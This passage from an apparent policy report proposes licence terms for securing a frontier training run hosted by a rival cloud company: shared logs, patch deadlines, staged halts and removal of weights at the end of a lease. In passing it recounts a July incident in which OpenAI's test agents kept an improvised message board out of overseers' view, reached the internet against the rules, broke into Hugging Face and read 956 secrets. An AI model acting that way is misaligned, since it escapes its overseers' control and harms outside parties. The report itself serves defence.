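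Comparing evidence on 17 July would have been too late for Hugging Face, since the agents broke in between 11 and 13 July. To prevent the break-in, OpenAI needed better communication among its own staff. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

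The main dates agree with METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), in which outside researchers examined the agents' records. METR also gives 4 July for the server failure that led to the discovery on 5 July, 7 July for the restart and 11 July for the start of the attack. But OpenAI's investigation was outside METR's scope, so the account of who at OpenAI knew what, and when, comes only from OpenAI. The date of OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face is uncertain. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists it under 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI, while the technical report puts it on 17 July.

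### Shared logs and a joint contact

The licence for the example run should require Host B to send Developer A its records of management plane commands, repairs, entries to the halls and outbound traffic, within minutes and at no extra charge. In return, Developer A should tell Host B about failed attestation checks and unusual requests for keys. It shouldn't share details of the training, because Host B is a competitor.

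Each company should keep its copy of the records where the other can't alter it, from the first day of the run until at least six months after the last weights have left the site. If the companies kept records for only 30 days, they would have lost the first 60 days of them by the end of the run. Logs sent from inside the protected area also count towards the limit on outbound traffic. At 1 megabit per second, the cluster can send out only about 11 gigabytes a day, so the companies have to choose which records to send.

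Access to logs is useful only if someone reads them. Once a week, Host B could run a harmless but suspicious-looking command, agreed in advance with the licensing body, without warning Developer A's analysts. If the analysts miss it, the licensing body should give the shared logs no credit until the companies fix the problem.

The licence should also require each company to have a contact on duty at all hours. Both contacts need advance permission to exchange server names, account names, network addresses and digital fingerprints of stolen credentials. The fingerprints let them check whether they have found the same credential without revealing it. OpenAI and Hugging Face recognised from details like these that they were dealing with the same incident.

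Each contact should hear from researchers as well as security staff, because a researcher may be the first to notice a training job behaving strangely. The contacts also need a way to communicate without either company's email, which an intruder may be reading.

### Patch deadlines

For the example run, the licence might allow three days to fix a flaw that attackers already use or that could expose the weights, and 14 days for other serious flaws. Many of the neoclouds SemiAnalysis studied updated their software monthly or less often. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took control of one of its machines through a recent Linux flaw that was already public.

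Three days is demanding but possible for a cluster of 12,500 servers. Host B would have to update about 174 servers an hour. If each server were offline for an hour, about 1.4 per cent of the cluster would be idle at any time, and the run could continue if there were enough spare servers.

The deadline has to bind both companies. Developer A must add the new version to its approved list before Host B installs it, because otherwise the updated servers could not get a key. After the installation, Developer A must remove the old version from the list. A server that misses the deadline should lose access to the key, so that the run continues without that server.

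FedRAMP's exception for emergencies would be dangerous here. If Host B could install any firmware by declaring an emergency, so could an executive who wanted to steal the weights. Host B should still be able to disconnect or switch off equipment at once. But new software should always need Developer A's approval, so Developer A must have someone available at night to give it.

### A right to stop the run

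A right to stop the run does little good if people hesitate to use it. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03, but responders did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's cloud systems. A delay of that length, about five and a half hours, would also give a thief with a 10-gigabit connection time to copy Developer A's weights six times.

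Cost is one reason to hesitate. At Host B's rent, an idle cluster costs Developer A $200,000 an hour, and many alerts turn out to be false. The licence could reduce the pressure by dividing a halt into three steps:

1. Close every outbound connection from the area that holds the weights. Training can continue, so either company's contact can order this step on suspicion alone.
2. Pause the training jobs and stop releasing keys. Developer A or the licensing body can order this step.
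3. Switch off the servers. This clears the weights from the chips' memory but also destroys evidence there, so the contacts should first save what they can, unless a theft is in progress.

Host B needs the right to cut the power in a fire or another danger to people. To keep Host B from using halts to delay a rival, the licence could require it to get the licensing body's agreement for any halt it orders that lasts longer than four hours.

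Someone also has to decide when the run can restart. For each theory about the stolen key, Microsoft asked its teams to prove three things: how the theft happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. A licensing body can't always insist on the first, which Microsoft still hadn't proved after nine months, but it should require evidence for the other two and new keys for everything the intruder might have reached.

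### Removing the weights when a lease ends

Two leases matter in the example run: Developer A's rental of the cluster and, if Host B doesn't own the building, Host B's lease from its landlord. Either could end while weights are still on the site. The exit plan should cover both and follow these steps:

1. Developer A and Host B compare their lists of every place that may hold weights, including storage disks, crash reports and removed parts.
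2. Developer A copies the checkpoints it wants to keep onto encrypted disks, takes them to an approved site and checks that it can restore them.
3. The companies stop the run and switch off the servers to clear the chips' memory.
4. Developer A destroys the keys to the encrypted copies left behind, and Host B wipes or shreds any disk that might hold unencrypted data.
5. An inspector checks the result before Host B gives the halls to another tenant or returns them to the landlord.

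The second step needs physical disks because sending the finished weights at 1 megabit per second would take about a year. The backups at Host C need separate keys, or Developer A would lose the backups too in the fourth step.

Finding every copy may be the hardest part. If Developer A kept all its hourly checkpoints, a 90-day run would produce 2,160, totalling about 60 petabytes. After the July incident, OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had locked down the weights of the models involved, but they later found another checkpoint from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI was searching its own systems, whereas Developer A would also have to search Host B's.

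Before the run, the companies should rehearse the plan with a dummy model of the same size. An inspector could hide a few marked files in likely places, such as the server that collects crash reports, and see whether the companies find them. The rehearsal also shows how long removal takes. If it takes nine days, both leases should require at least nine days' notice, and ideally another week. To prepare for a sudden loss of the site, the companies should practise the third and fourth steps alone. These could protect most copies within hours, though Developer A would lose any progress since its last backup.
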